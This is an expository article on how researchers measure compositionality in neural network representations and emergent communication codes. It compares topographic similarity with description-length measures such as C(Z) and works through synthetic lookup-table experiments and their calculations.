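# Measuring whether neural network representations are compositional: what synthetic ground-truth tests can validate

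## Why test a measure of compositionality on artificial representations?

A system is compositional if it makes many complex things by combining a small stock of parts according to regular rules. Human language is the standard example. An English speaker who knows the words and the grammar can understand a sentence that nobody has uttered before. Machine learning researchers ask whether the internal representations of neural networks are compositional too. A vision network trained on images of cows and images of beaches, but never on an image of a cow on a beach, may still handle such an image well. One possible explanation is that its representation of the scene has one part for the cow and another for the beach. Testing that explanation requires a measure that assigns a number to how compositional the network's representations are. Several such measures exist, and they disagree. To find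 out which to trust, some researchers run them on artificial representations, which they construct themselves using a procedure they know in full.

In this literature, a *representation* is a table of numbers. Suppose a network that classifies images is given 1,000 pictures of coloured shapes. For each picture, every unit in a given layer produces a number, its activation. If the layer has 512 units, each picture becomes a row of 512 numbers, and the whole set becomes a table of 1,000 rows and 512 columns. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) uses Z for this table.

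A row can also hold a message. In research on emergent communication, two networks play a game in which a speaker network receives an object and sends a string of symbols, and a listener network has to pick that object out of a set. The symbols have no meaning at the start, and the networks develop a code as they learn to win. Whether the rows hold activations or messages, nothing in the table labels a part as meaning "blue".

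### Parts, wholes and a rule for joining them

The classical principle of compositionality, in the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) uses as its reference point, holds that a complex expression's structure and the meanings of its constituents determine its meaning. Someone who understands "the soup is cold" and "the tea is hot" will also understand "the soup is hot". Idioms are the usual exception, since the meanings of the words in "kicked the bucket" don't explain why it means "died". The principle can also apply outside language. A no-left-turn sign combines a red circle and slash with a bent arrow, and both parts mean much the same thing on other road signs.

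In 1970 the logician Richard Montague gave the principle an algebraic form. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, adapts it to neural networks. In slightly simplified notation, the condition is:

f(a combined with b) = f(a) ∗ f(b)

Here f is the rule that turns a description into its representation, and ∗ is a fixed operation that joins two representations. The condition holds when, for every combination, the representation of the whole equals the representations of its parts joined with ∗. For example, the representation of "blue circle" must equal the representations of "blue" and "circle" joined with ∗. Mathematicians call such an f a homomorphism, or a structure-preserving map.

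Andreas points out that the test is meaningless unless the operation ∗ is restricted. As long as every input has its own description, one can define f(a) ∗ f(b) as whatever the system produces for the combination, so every code passes. Philosophers of language encountered the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1983 proof by Janssen that practically any assignment of meanings can be made compositional if one may rewrite the syntax to suit. Anyone who wants to measure compositionality therefore has to decide beforehand how to limit the ways parts can be combined.

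Four objects are enough to illustrate the condition. The example compares three codes, where ∗ means writing one letter after another. The codes and all the arithmetic on them below are illustrative and don't come from any of the papers.

| Object | Regular code | Half-regular code | Arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue circle | ac | ac | fa |
| blue square | ad | ad | dc |
| red circle | bc | be | ea |
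| red square | bd | bf | ba |

In the regular code, *a* stands for blue, *b* for red, *c* for circle and *d* for square, and the equation holds for all four objects. In the half-regular code, the first letter still gives the colour, but a circle is *c* when blue and *e* when red. Someone who had learned three of these messages could guess the first letter of the fourth but not the second. In the arbitrary code, *a* appears in three messages but marks neither a colour nor a shape. Researchers call such a code *holistic*, because a message has meaning only as a whole.

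Read strictly, the equation is a yes-or-no test, and the half-regular code fails it just as the arbitrary one does. A useful measure has to give degrees of compositionality. Elmoznino and colleagues criticize the classical principle on the same grounds. They argue that human language fails a yes-or-no test because it has a good deal of context-dependence, yet linguists regard it as largely compositional.

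### Scoring a code by its distances

Most work on emergent communication measures compositionality with *topographic similarity*, which some papers call topological similarity. Researchers usually trace it to *Understanding Linguistic Evolution by Visualizing the Emergence of Topographic Mappings* (Brighton and Kirby, 2006), which starts from the observation that similar meanings tend to have similar signals. For example, "large olive pike" and "large olive tench" share most of their words and most of their meaning. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, describes how to compute the measure from a sample of objects. For every pair, researchers measure the distance between the two objects and the distance between their messages. Topographic similarity is the correlation between the two lists of distances.

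For the objects here, distance can be the number of attributes that differ. For messages the usual choice is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions or substitutions that turns one string into the other. Four objects make six pairs:

| Pair | Attributes that differ | Regular | Half-regular | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
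| blue circle, red circle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| blue circle, red square | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| blue square, red circle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| blue square, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Write x for the distance between two objects and y for the distance between their messages, with x̄ and ȳ for the averages. The correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

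For the regular code, the two columns are identical, so r = 1. For the half-regular code, x̄ is 4/3 and ȳ is 5/3. The products of the deviations from these means sum to 2/3, and the squared deviations sum to 4/3 in each column, so r = 0.5. For the arbitrary code, the average message distance is 1.5 both for pairs that differ in one attribute and for pairs that differ in two, so r = 0.

Elmoznino and colleagues correlate the distances themselves (Pearson's correlation), while the survey's recipe correlates their ranks (Spearman's). The two methods give the same result here because every column contains only two different values.

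With only four objects, topographic similarity depends heavily on chance. There are 24 ways to assign the regular code's four messages to the objects, and topographic similarity is 1 for eight of them and −0.5 for the other sixteen. The average is 0, consistent with the value near 0 that *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) gives for a random code, but no single assignment scores 0.

### A score without an answer to check it against

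A compositionality score for a trained network is hard to interpret. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues had pairs of networks play the communication game with 463 everyday concepts, such as cat and sofa. When they raised the maximum message length from 2 symbols to 5 and then to 10, topographic similarity rose from 0.13 to 0.16 to 0.26. A score of 0.26 could mean that the code is mostly arbitrary with a little structure, or that it is quite regular in some way that a correlation of distances mostly misses. No one designed the code, so no one can look up which is true. Lazaridou and colleagues remark that they know of no formal definition that would allow a definitive measure, and *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication* (2023) attributes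 the difficulty to the grammars being "a-priori unknown". Activations are no easier to interpret, since a row of 512 numbers comes with no grammar at all.

One way around this is to compare the measure with human judgments. Andreas took vectors for two-word English phrases and scored each phrase by tree reconstruction error, the error that remains when the best-fitting vectors for the parts are combined to approximate the vector of the whole. He then compared these errors with human ratings of compositionality, which are high for "graduate student" and low for "gravy train". Phrases with larger errors tended to have lower ratings, as expected, but the correlation was modest (−0.34). This method is also limited to representations of things people can rate, such as phrases, and can't be used on an unlabelled layer of a vision network.

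Artificial representations turn the problem round. The experimenter starts from a *generating program*, a procedure that produces the table, and so knows how the table came about before any measure touches it. A very small program might work like this:

1. Choose a description, such as "blue circle". Elmoznino and colleagues call a description of this kind, a sequence of discrete symbols, a *sentence*.
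2. Look up a vector for each word, say (0.9, −0.2) for "blue" and (0.1, 0.7) for "circle".
3. Join the vectors end to end, which gives (0.9, −0.2, 0.1, 0.7).
4. Add a small random number to each entry, and store the result as one row.

A few thousand rounds produce a table that looks much like a network's activations, except that the experimenter knows its parts, the rule that joins them and the amount of noise. The experimenter can also change one of these while holding the others fixed, which is nearly impossible with a trained network. Elmoznino and colleagues tested their own measure, C(Z), in this way. It is a ratio of two description lengths. They describe the experiments as "less about empirically estimating compositionality in practice" than about whether the definition matches intuition.

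Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) did something similar with messages in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*. They wrote nine codes by hand for objects that each had one of 25 colours and one of 25 shapes, and ran seven measures on the codes.

### What a known program can settle

A test of this kind can check whether the calculation is right, because the known program determines the correct answer. The regular code above must have a topographic similarity of 1, so software that prints 0.7 has a bug. Similarly, Andreas proves that tree reconstruction error is zero for every input exactly when Montague's equation holds, which gives another known value to check against.

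It can also check whether the score changes in the right direction. Topographic similarity falls from 1 for the regular code to 0.5 for the half-regular one and 0 for the arbitrary one, as most people would expect. But the program records only that a red circle has *e* where a blue one has *c*, and the experimenter judges that this makes the code less compositional.

It is harder to establish whether the score measures compositionality or only something that often goes with it. A fourth code for the same objects uses *ac* for the blue circle, *ad* for the blue square, *bd* for the red circle and *bc* for the red square. The first letter gives the colour and the second gives the shape, but *c* and *d* swap meanings for red objects. This is one of the sixteen unlucky deals, so its topographic similarity is −0.5. That is well below the score of the arbitrary code, even though this code follows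 a simple rule and the arbitrary code follows none.

*Information Structure in Mappings* raises a related concern. Synonyms and free word order can give similar meanings dissimilar signals, which lowers topographic similarity even when the language is compositional.

Psychologists have long dealt with this gap between a concept and the test used to measure it. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) describe a task in which an animal sees two matching shapes and has to choose another matching pair over a mismatched one. Researchers took success to mean that the animal understood the relation "same". Later work found that some animals were responding to how much variety a set of items contained, without reasoning about relations. Vegner and colleagues conclude that passing such a test is at best evidence for the concept,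 and that the strength of the evidence depends on how closely the test and the concept are connected.

People have to judge how compositional an artificial representation is, because the program that generates it sets the parts, the rule for combining them and the noise, but not the degree of compositionality. Elmoznino and colleagues hold that a formal definition should agree with intuitions about compositionality, extend them in useful ways and be quantitatively consistent. Korbak and colleagues likewise describe their hand-written codes as "aligned with linguistic intuitions".

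People can also disagree about whether a code is compositional even when they understand it completely. Someone who thinks a part must contribute the same thing wherever it appears will want a low score for the code in which *c* and *d* trade places. Korbak and colleagues would count such a code as compositional, and ordinary English supports their view. "Good" adds one thing to "cook" and another to "climber", yet few linguists would deny that "good cook" is compositional.

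## How can compositionality be scored as a ratio of description lengths?

Any code can pass the classical test if the rule that joins its parts may be arbitrary. A graded measure therefore has to penalise arbitrary rules. Elmoznino and colleagues do this using description length, since an arbitrary rule amounts to a list of cases and takes longer to describe than a regular one. Their measure, C(Z), is the length of the shortest description of a representation divided by the length of its shortest description given the parts. *Towards a Formal Theory of Representational Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2025), a later conference paper, presents the same definition.

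They have three objections to the classical principle besides its yes-or-no form. First, it assumes that every meaning has a complex expression, but a network layer comes with no expressions. Second, it refers to the expression's structure, but a sentence is only a string, and linguists supply its grammatical analysis. Third, it allows any function from parts to whole, even a list of idioms, so "he kicked the bucket" satisfies the principle although it is supposed to be a counterexample.

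### What an exception costs

The idea of counting the rule's length is older than C(Z). In *From compositional to systematic semantics*, the computer scientist Włodek Zadrozny proved a result much like Janssen's. He later proposed counting symbols as a remedy in *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*.

Zadrozny's example has ten verbs and 100 nouns, which make 1,000 two-word phrases. Every phrase has the expected meaning except "kick bucket", which means "die". A function that lists each phrase's meaning in a table technically obeys the classical principle, but the table and its word lists take about 30,000 symbols. A grammar that puts the ordinary verbs in one class and the ordinary nouns in another, with separate rules for phrases containing "kick" or "bucket", takes fewer than 300. Zadrozny therefore defines a compositional semantics as the shortest encoding that obeys the principle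 and covers as many expressions as possible. For these phrases, the definition gives a formal reason to call "kick" the idiomatic word and "bucket" an ordinary one.

### Counting bits

Symbol counts depend on the notation. Elmoznino and colleagues use a more general quantity, *Kolmogorov complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints x and then stops.

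A short program, such as "print 01 half a million times", can print a string of a million binary digits that repeats 01. A string of the same length that records coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

The conditional version, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. If y is a copy of x, K(x|y) is close to zero. These lengths depend on the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages they differ by at most a constant that is the same for all objects. A more serious drawback is that no procedure can compute K for every string, and a practical compressor gives only an upper bound.

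Description lengths are simpler to calculate for data that follow a known probability distribution. An item with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A word that makes up half of a text takes 1 bit each time it occurs, a word with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and a word with probability 1/1,000 takes about 10. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, comes very close to these lengths. Decoding also requires the distribution, so a complete description has to include it.

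### The program behind the score

Elmoznino and colleagues assume that the shortest program for a compositional representation has a particular form. Suppose that Z holds a network's activations for pictures of coloured shapes. The program contains four things:

1. A probability distribution over sentences, p_w. Its cost, K(p_w), is low if the words occur independently and higher if the choice of each word depends on the others.
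2. The sentences themselves, W, one for each row. The sentence for row n costs −log₂ p_w(w_n) bits, so common sentences are cheap and rare ones expensive. The total is K(W|p_w).
3. The semantics function f, which turns each sentence into a vector. Its cost is K(f).
4. Corrections. A sentence such as "blue circle" rarely gives the exact activations, so f supplies the centre and spread of a normal distribution, and the true row costs more bits the less probable it is under that distribution. The total is K(Z|W,f).

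The sentences need not resemble English. They are whatever strings of discrete symbols give the best compression. The activations also need rounding to a finite precision, since an exact real number would take infinitely many bits. Adding the four costs gives the length of the whole program:

K(Z) = K(p_w) + K(W|p_w) + K(f) + K(Z|W,f)

where p_w, W and f are the ones that make the sum as small as possible. Someone who already has the sentences needs only the last two items, and the score is the ratio of the two lengths:

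C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W), where K(Z|W) = K(f) + K(Z|W,f)

The denominator appears again inside the numerator, so the score is equal to

1 + [K(p_w) + K(W|p_w)] / [K(f) + K(Z|W,f)]

This form shows why the minimum score is 1: description lengths can't be negative. The score has no upper limit. A high score requires sentences that carry a lot of information, and short descriptions of both the rule that interprets them and the errors it leaves.

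### Four representations

Elmoznino and colleagues explain the measure with imaginary representations. The table gives invented description lengths for four of them, in thousands of bits, to show which term is responsible for each score.

| Representation | Sentences and their distribution | Semantics function | Corrections | C(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors joined end to end | 40 | 5 | 5 | 50/10 = 5 |
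| Arbitrary clusters | 40 | 400 | 5 | 445/405 ≈ 1.1 |
| Smooth data | 40 | 5 | 400 | 445/405 ≈ 1.1 |
| A constant | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/1 = 1 |

In the arbitrary case, the rows form tight clusters, one for each possible sentence, and the centres lie at random positions, so the function f has to store every centre separately. With a vocabulary of ten words and sentences of four words, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 centres. If each centre has 64 coordinates, f must contain 640,000 numbers. If each centre instead consists of four word vectors joined end to end, f needs only ten vectors of 16 numbers, or 160 numbers in all, plus a short instruction to join them. The size of the arbitrary table grows exponentially with sentence length, while the number of word vectors depends only on the vocabulary.

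The same contrast holds for codes that pair objects with messages. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, contains an informal proof that compositional one-to-one mappings have a much lower upper bound on their Kolmogorov complexity than typical arbitrary ones. An illustrative count, not taken from the thesis, shows how large the gap can be. Suppose objects have two attributes with eight values each, and messages have two letters with eight choices for each. There are 64! ways to pair the 64 objects with the 64 messages, so specifying one takes about 296 bits. A regular code is specified by which position in the message stands for which attribute and which symbol stands for each value. There are only 2 × 8! × 8! such codes, so specifying one takes about 32 bits. For the four objects in the earlier examples, the same count gives 4.6 bits against 3, a difference so small that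 the choice of programming language would outweigh it.

The score can fall between these extremes, for example when a rule depends on pairs of words, or treats most words independently with a few exceptions. Elmoznino and colleagues also expect a high score when f reuses a few modules, or when the same change to a sentence always has the same effect. If replacing "blue" with "red" always adds the same vector, f can store that vector once. A code in which two letters swap meanings for red objects needs only a short extra instruction, even though it scores poorly on topographic similarity.

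A constant representation gets the minimum score even though its function f is as simple as possible. A single word with probability 1 describes every row, so the sentences take zero bits to encode and carry no information. Elmoznino and colleagues regard this result as essential, because a compositional system should express many things with few means.

The low score expected for a representation that varies continuously is less certain. Elmoznino and colleagues expect it because discrete sentences can only identify the nearest of a finite set of points, so the corrections have to supply the rest. But a program could encode the remaining digits as extra words, using a distribution that matches their frequencies and an f that decodes them. The total length would be about the same, but the corrections would take almost no bits and the score would be far higher. The definition selects the shortest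 program and has no rule for choosing between two programs of practically equal length.

### Why the user may not choose the sentences

In C(Z), the distribution, the sentences and the semantics function must all come from the shortest program. Otherwise, users could raise the score at will, for example by padding the sentences with meaningless words, which the shortest program leaves out. Suppose the first representation in the table has 1,000 rows, and someone adds ten such words to each sentence, each chosen by a coin toss. Describing the sentences now takes 10,000 more bits, but the denominator hardly changes because the function f can ignore the added words. The score rises from 5 to about 6, although the representation is the same.

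This requirement also lets the measure apply to a layer without labels, since the parts are whatever gives the best compression, whereas Andreas's tree reconstruction error needs someone to supply the parts. But finding the shortest program means searching an enormous space of distributions, sentences and functions. Elmoznino and colleagues outline how a neural network might approximate this search, but they don't carry it out. In their synthetic tests, they instead calculate the four terms from the known generating program.

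The form of the program is also an assumption. If the true shortest program for Z has a very different form, the estimate of K(Z) may be much too high. Elmoznino and colleagues accept this risk because they want to know whether a representation resembles human thought, and they work from the hypothesis that thought combines discrete concepts. The assumption is harder to defend for other kinds of structure.

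Sometimes the sentences already exist. A researcher may have English captions and the vectors that a network produces for them, or messages and the objects they describe. For such cases Elmoznino and colleagues define *language-system compositionality*:

C^L(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W^L) = K(Z) / [K(f^L) + K(Z|W^L, f^L)]

Here W^L stands for the given sentences, and f^L is the semantics function in the shortest program that produces Z from them. Padding the sentences no longer raises the score, because the numerator is the length of the best description of Z alone. A score of 1 means that the sentences do not shorten the description of Z. A layer that encodes texture in a regular way could have a high C(Z) but a C^L(Z) close to 1 if the captions mention only objects. C^L(Z) is easier to estimate than C(Z), because it only requires measuring how well a model learns to predict Z from the sentences.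 It is the version that Elmoznino and colleagues apply to trained systems.

### A different definition: new structure in the whole

Elmoznino and Lajoie's blog post *Defining and quantifying compositional structure*, first published in August 2025, proposes another definition, which they present as going beyond the first. The post has no experimental results. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the idea in its current mathematical form and adds experiments.

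The guiding example is a computer program and its library, meaning the reusable functions that make the complete program as short as possible. Suppose two pieces of code each calculate the length of a vector once. Turning that calculation into a function doesn't shorten either piece alone, but it does shorten the combined program, where the calculation occurs twice. The best library for the combined program therefore contains a function that neither part's library had, which is what the new definition counts as compositional.

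Two unrelated programs don't qualify, because the best library for the pair is just their two libraries side by side. Two programs that already use the same library don't qualify either, since joining them only makes a longer program. Two programs do qualify if the best joint library rewrites functions from their separate libraries. For example, if one program has a function for multiplying matrices and the other has a function for vector length, the joint library may define vector length using matrix multiplication.

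For data of other kinds, a model takes the place of the library. A description of x has two parts, a model that captures its regularities and a remainder that records the details. Among the shortest descriptions, one picks the one with the simplest model and calls that model m_x. If x consists of the parts x_a and x_b, the new structure in the whole is

C(x_a, x_b → x) = K(m_x | m_{x_a}, m_{x_b})

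This score is a number of bits rather than a ratio, and its minimum is 0. It involves no sentences or semantics function, because the parts are pieces of the object itself. Noise goes into the remainder and adds nothing to this score, whereas the bits that correct for noise in C(Z) lower it. A more complicated f also lowers C(Z), all else being equal, but a complicated model raises this score if it becomes worthwhile only when the parts are combined.

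The two definitions give very different scores to a large table in which each row is a sentence's word vectors joined end to end. With little noise, C(Z) is high and rises with the number of rows, since each row adds a sentence while f stays the same. The new score for joining the two halves of the table is 0, because each half contains enough examples to reveal all the word vectors, so the halves and the whole have the same best model. This score is positive only when the pieces are too small to reveal all the regularities. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* therefore recommends dividing an object repeatedly and recording the score at every join, which gives a profile of where new structure appears.

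In their 2026 paper, Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues reversed the usual synthetic test, which builds an object with a known program and then scores it. They searched for objects with high scores and then examined them. In one experiment, they evolved strings of 128 symbols from an eight-symbol alphabet over 2,000 generations, in ten separate runs. Strings selected for compositional structure had more deeply nested patterns than strings selected for the total complexity of their model, although their grammars had fewer and shorter rules. This supports the claim that the score measures something other than the amount of structure. However, the check isn't fully independent, because they measured nesting with a method closely related to the one that calculated the score.

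In a second experiment, with small images and only three runs, selecting for compositional structure produced unified designs with repeated motifs, while selecting for total complexity tended to produce unrelated bands of colour. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to confirm objectively that such images contain a hierarchy of features. They have not yet established how much the scores depend on the choice of compressor, or which way of dividing an object is right, though they conjecture that the right division is the one with the highest total score.

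## Does the score follow intuition when the lookup table is changed?

Elmoznino and colleagues first test C(Z) on a program with a few settings, which they change one at a time. It works like the small "blue circle" program described earlier, but uses N random sentences of M words each, drawn from a vocabulary of K words, and a *lookup table* that lists a random vector for each word. Each row has D numbers. By default, N is 1,000, M is 16, K is 10 and D is 64, so each word supplies four numbers. The last setting is the *chunk size*, q, the number of neighbouring words that share one entry in the lookup table, which is normally 1. Elmoznino and colleagues call q "disentanglement", although a larger q means a less disentangled representation.

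They varied M, K, D and q separately, with ten random seeds at each value. For each sweep, they described how compositionality should intuitively change and compared this with the changes in C(Z) and in topographic similarity, here the correlation between distances among sentences and distances among rows. C(Z) changed as they expected in all four sweeps, but topographic similarity did so only for chunk size.

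### Four expectations

The sentence-length sweep runs from one word to 64, while each row keeps its 64 numbers. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that nobody would call a representation compositional if its sentences had one word each, and that compositionality should rise as the same row divides into more parts. C(Z) rose with sentence length, while topographic similarity fell. C(Z) rose because longer sentences carry more information, which adds to the numerator, and shorter word vectors make the lookup table smaller, which reduces K(f).

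Elmoznino and colleagues expect compositionality to peak at an intermediate vocabulary size. Sentences can't express anything with only one word, and when the vocabulary is very large and sentences are very short, the variety comes from the stock of words and hardly at all from combining them. C(Z) rose sharply at first and then declined steadily. Each extra word makes the sentences more informative but also adds a vector to the table, and the table's growing size eventually outweighs the gain. In an appendix, they repeat the sweep for several sentence lengths and find that the best vocabulary is larger when sentences are longer. Topographic similarity did not rise at first. Their report that it was highest for a vocabulary of one word can't be right, because all sentences would then be identical and the correlation undefined, and the sweep they list starts at two.

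The third sweep increases the number of dimensions from 16 to 160, or from one number per word to ten. The researchers reason that longer word vectors make a representation more expressive only by making individual words more complex, while the ways of combining them stay the same, so compositionality should fall. C(Z) did fall, which they attribute to the growing lookup table, but topographic similarity rose.

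The chunk size, q, represents dependence on context. When words share a table entry, each word's contribution depends on its neighbours, as it does in an idiom such as "break a leg". Both measures fell as q increased. C(Z) fell because the table needs an entry for every possible chunk, so it grows with q. With the default settings, the table holds 40 numbers when q is 1, 800 when q is 2 and 160,000 when q is 4.

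### What the formula predicts

Because the program is so simple, the trends in C(Z) can be worked out on paper. The numbers below follow from the paper's formulas and listed settings, but they don't appear in the paper. Storing one number from the lookup table takes about 8.69 bits, the average cost of a draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, rounded to the nearest 0.01. If b stands for the number of bits needed to correct the noise in one entry of Z, then for a chunk size of 1

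C(Z) − 1 ≈ N·M·log₂K / (8.69·K·D/M + b·N·D)

The numerator is the number of bits needed to encode the sentences. The denominator contains the number of bits for the lookup table and the number for the corrections. The formula leaves out the bits that describe the distribution of sentences, which are about 7 out of 53,000 by default.

Without noise, b is zero and the expression becomes

C(Z) − 1 ≈ N·M²·log₂K / (8.69·K·D)

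The excess over 1 grows with the square of sentence length M, because doubling M doubles the description length of the sentences and halves the size of the table. Doubling D halves the excess. With larger chunks, the table has K^q entries instead of K, each q times as long.

The paper's default settings include noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the same as the rounding step. Correcting for it takes about 2 bits per entry. Z has 64,000 entries, so the corrections take about 130,000 bits, while the whole lookup table takes about 350. The next table gives the score at both ends of each sweep, with and without this noise. The chunk-size row stops at 4 because a chunk size of 8 would require a lookup table of 3.2 billion numbers. The last column previews a later calculation for topographic similarity.

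| Setting | Range | C(Z) without noise | C(Z) with the listed noise | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 1 to 64 | 1.6 to about 2,450 | 1.02 to 2.6 | 0.87 to 0.22 |
| Vocabulary size | 2 to 100 | 231 to 32, with a peak of 244 at 3 | 1.1 to 1.8 | 1 to 0.14 |
| Dimensions | 16 to 160 | 613 to 62 | 2.6 to 1.2 | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Chunk size | 1 to 4 | 154 to 1.04 | 1.4 to 1.03 | 0.41 to about 0 |

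For sentence length, dimensions and chunk size, C(Z) moves in the direction that Elmoznino and colleagues report, with or without noise, but the reasons differ. They write that only the lookup table grows when the dimensions increase, which is true without noise. With the noise they list, the corrections grow in the same proportion and make up more than 99% of the denominator, so almost all of the fall in C(Z) comes from having more noisy numbers to correct.

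Noise also hides much of the effect of context-dependence on the score. Going from single words to pairs makes the table 20 times as large. Without noise, this lowers the score from 154 to 8.6, but with the listed noise it only lowers it from 1.41 to 1.39. The score doesn't drop seriously until chunks of four, when the table takes about ten times as long to describe as the corrections and longer than listing the data directly.

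### The vocabulary peak depends on noise

Noise changes the shape of the curve only in the vocabulary-size sweep. Without noise, vocabulary size K affects the score only through log₂K / K. This fraction is largest when K equals e, about 2.72, and the best whole number is 3. The fraction does not include sentence length M, so the best vocabulary has three words whether the sentences have two words or 64. This conflicts with Elmoznino and colleagues' starting intuition that the right vocabulary size depends on sentence length.

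Their appendix found a peak that moves, and noise explains how it can. Setting the derivative of the full formula to zero gives the condition for the peak:

K(ln K − 1) = N·M·b / 8.69

The left side grows with K, so a larger M on the right means a larger best vocabulary, as they observed. Corrections add a fixed amount to the denominator, however many words there are. While that amount makes up most of the denominator, an extra word adds information but barely increases the denominator, so the vocabulary can grow until the table is large by comparison. Longer sentences use shorter word vectors, so the table reaches that size at a larger vocabulary.

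With noise at 2 bits per entry, though, the default settings and the published formula don't produce the curve that Elmoznino and colleagues report, which rises sharply and then falls steadily. The calculated peak lies near 70 words for one-word sentences, near 210 for four-word sentences and near 675 for the default 16. The sweep stops at 100 words, so at the default length C(Z) should still be rising when it ends. For the peak to lie below 100, the noise would have to add less than about 0.2 bits per entry, a tenth of what the listed settings imply. Perhaps the plotted runs used less noise than the paper lists.

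The condition for the peak also contains N, the number of rows. With 10,000 sentences and the listed noise, the best vocabulary for 16-word sentences rises from about 675 words to about 5,000. Nothing in the original intuition suggests that a representation's ideal vocabulary should depend on how many rows are sampled from it.

### Why topographic similarity moves the other way

Topographic similarity needs two distances, and the survey *Emergent Language* lists several common choices for each. Suppose the distance between two sentences is the number of positions where their words differ (the Hamming distance), and the distance between two rows is the squared Euclidean distance. The noise is small enough to ignore.

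At any given position, two random sentences have the same word with probability 1/K, and a match adds nothing to either distance. A mismatch adds exactly 1 to the sentence distance, but the amount it adds to the row distance depends on the two words. If each word vector has d = D/M entries, the squared distance between two random word vectors has a mean of 2d and a variance of 8d.

Since all positions behave in the same way, the correlation for whole sentences is the same as for one position:

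r ≈ √[(2d)² / ((2d)² + K·8d)] = √[d / (d + 2K)]

By default d is 4 and K is 10, which gives 0.41. The approximation fails for a vocabulary of two, because there is only one pair of different words and therefore one distance between them, which makes the correlation exactly 1. Using Euclidean distance instead of its square changes these values but not the direction of the trends.

The formula accounts for all three trends that Elmoznino and colleagues regard as failures. Longer word vectors raise the correlation because random vectors with many coordinates are all roughly equally far apart, and the sentence distance counts all pairs of different words as equally far apart. A larger vocabulary lowers the correlation because matches become rare. With 100 words and 16 positions, two sentences have on average only 0.16 words in common, so nearly all sentence distances are 15 or 16, which leaves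 little variation to correlate with.

Sentence length lowers topographic similarity only because the experiment holds D at 64, so each word's vector shrinks from 64 numbers to one as sentences grow from one word to 64. If D grew in proportion to sentence length, topographic similarity would stay the same. The decline with sentence length and the rise with dimensions are therefore the same effect, and counting them as two failures overstates the case. Elmoznino and colleagues could still object that a measure of compositionality ought to rise when a representation gains parts, and that topographic similarity would not.

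Larger chunks lower the correlation for another reason. When two words share an entry, replacing one changes the vector as much as replacing both. The same method gives a correlation of about 0.08 for pairs of words and almost zero for chunks of four. The lookup table with single words is a structure-preserving map, but it scores 0.41, well short of the maximum. This conflicts with the explanation from Elmoznino and colleagues, who say that topographic similarity follows intuition here because it is designed to be maximal for such a map.

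### What a defender of topographic similarity could reply

The measure is still widely used. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), for example, applied it to agents that forage together, taking the positions and scores of items as the meanings of the agents' messages. The measure's users have a different intuition in mind from the one behind the sweeps. For Lazaridou and colleagues, similar objects should have similar messages. This does not specify how many parts a message should have or how long the description of each part may be.

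On this view, a low score for the lookup table is reasonable. The words have random vectors, so two sentences that differ by one word may have rows that are close together or far apart. The number of differing words therefore doesn't predict the distance between rows well, and the score of 0.41 correctly reflects this.

A defender could also attribute the three disputed trends to the sentence distance. Suppose each mismatch counted as the squared distance between the two word vectors instead of as 1. For single words without noise, the sentence distance would then equal the row distance for every pair. Topographic similarity would be 1 at every sentence length, vocabulary size and number of dimensions, so the trends would disappear. This change requires the word vectors, which nobody has before analysing a trained network, but it shows that the sweeps tested topographic similarity together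 with a particular choice of distance.

The choice of distance also affects scores in practice. *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication* (2019) examined codes that networks developed for sets of objects, such as two As and one B. Some of these codes had low topographic similarity when the distance between meanings was the number of differing attributes, and much higher topographic similarity when it was Euclidean. In one example, the messages for "two As and one B" and "four As and one B" each differ by a single letter from the message for "one A and one B", although four is further from one than two is. Edit distance doesn't reflect this difference, just as the sentence distance in the lookup-table experiment doesn't reflect that some words have similar vectors.

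Trained networks don't necessarily follow the trends in the sweeps either. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) trained communicating networks with 42 combinations of vocabulary size and message length. Contrary to expectation, vocabulary size affected topographic similarity more than message length did. Topographic similarity was higher for short messages with a large vocabulary, especially when training included an extra term based on representational similarity. Short messages also give high values in the lookup table, but there a large vocabulary lowers them. The two results are compatible because the lookup-table program uses all its words equally often and at random, whereas networks develop their use of words during training.

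These replies don't resolve the problem topographic similarity has with one-word sentences. Its value there is 0.87, the highest in the sentence-length sweep, even though the representation has no parts to combine. *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer* (2022) separately criticizes the measure for rewarding codes in which each symbol describes one attribute and ignores context, word forms and the relations between a verb and its arguments. Elmoznino and colleagues still consider topographic similarity a reasonable heuristic, because simple semantics functions tend to preserve the structure of their inputs.

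### Doubtful intuitions

The expectation about dimensions is the least secure of the four. Suppose two representations have the same ten words and rule for joining them, but one uses four numbers per word and the other uses ten. In both, a row is completely determined by its words and their order, and each word contributes the same vector wherever it occurs. Montague's equation holds equally well for both. It isn't obvious why the second should be less compositional, any more than English would become less compositional if its nouns had richer meanings.

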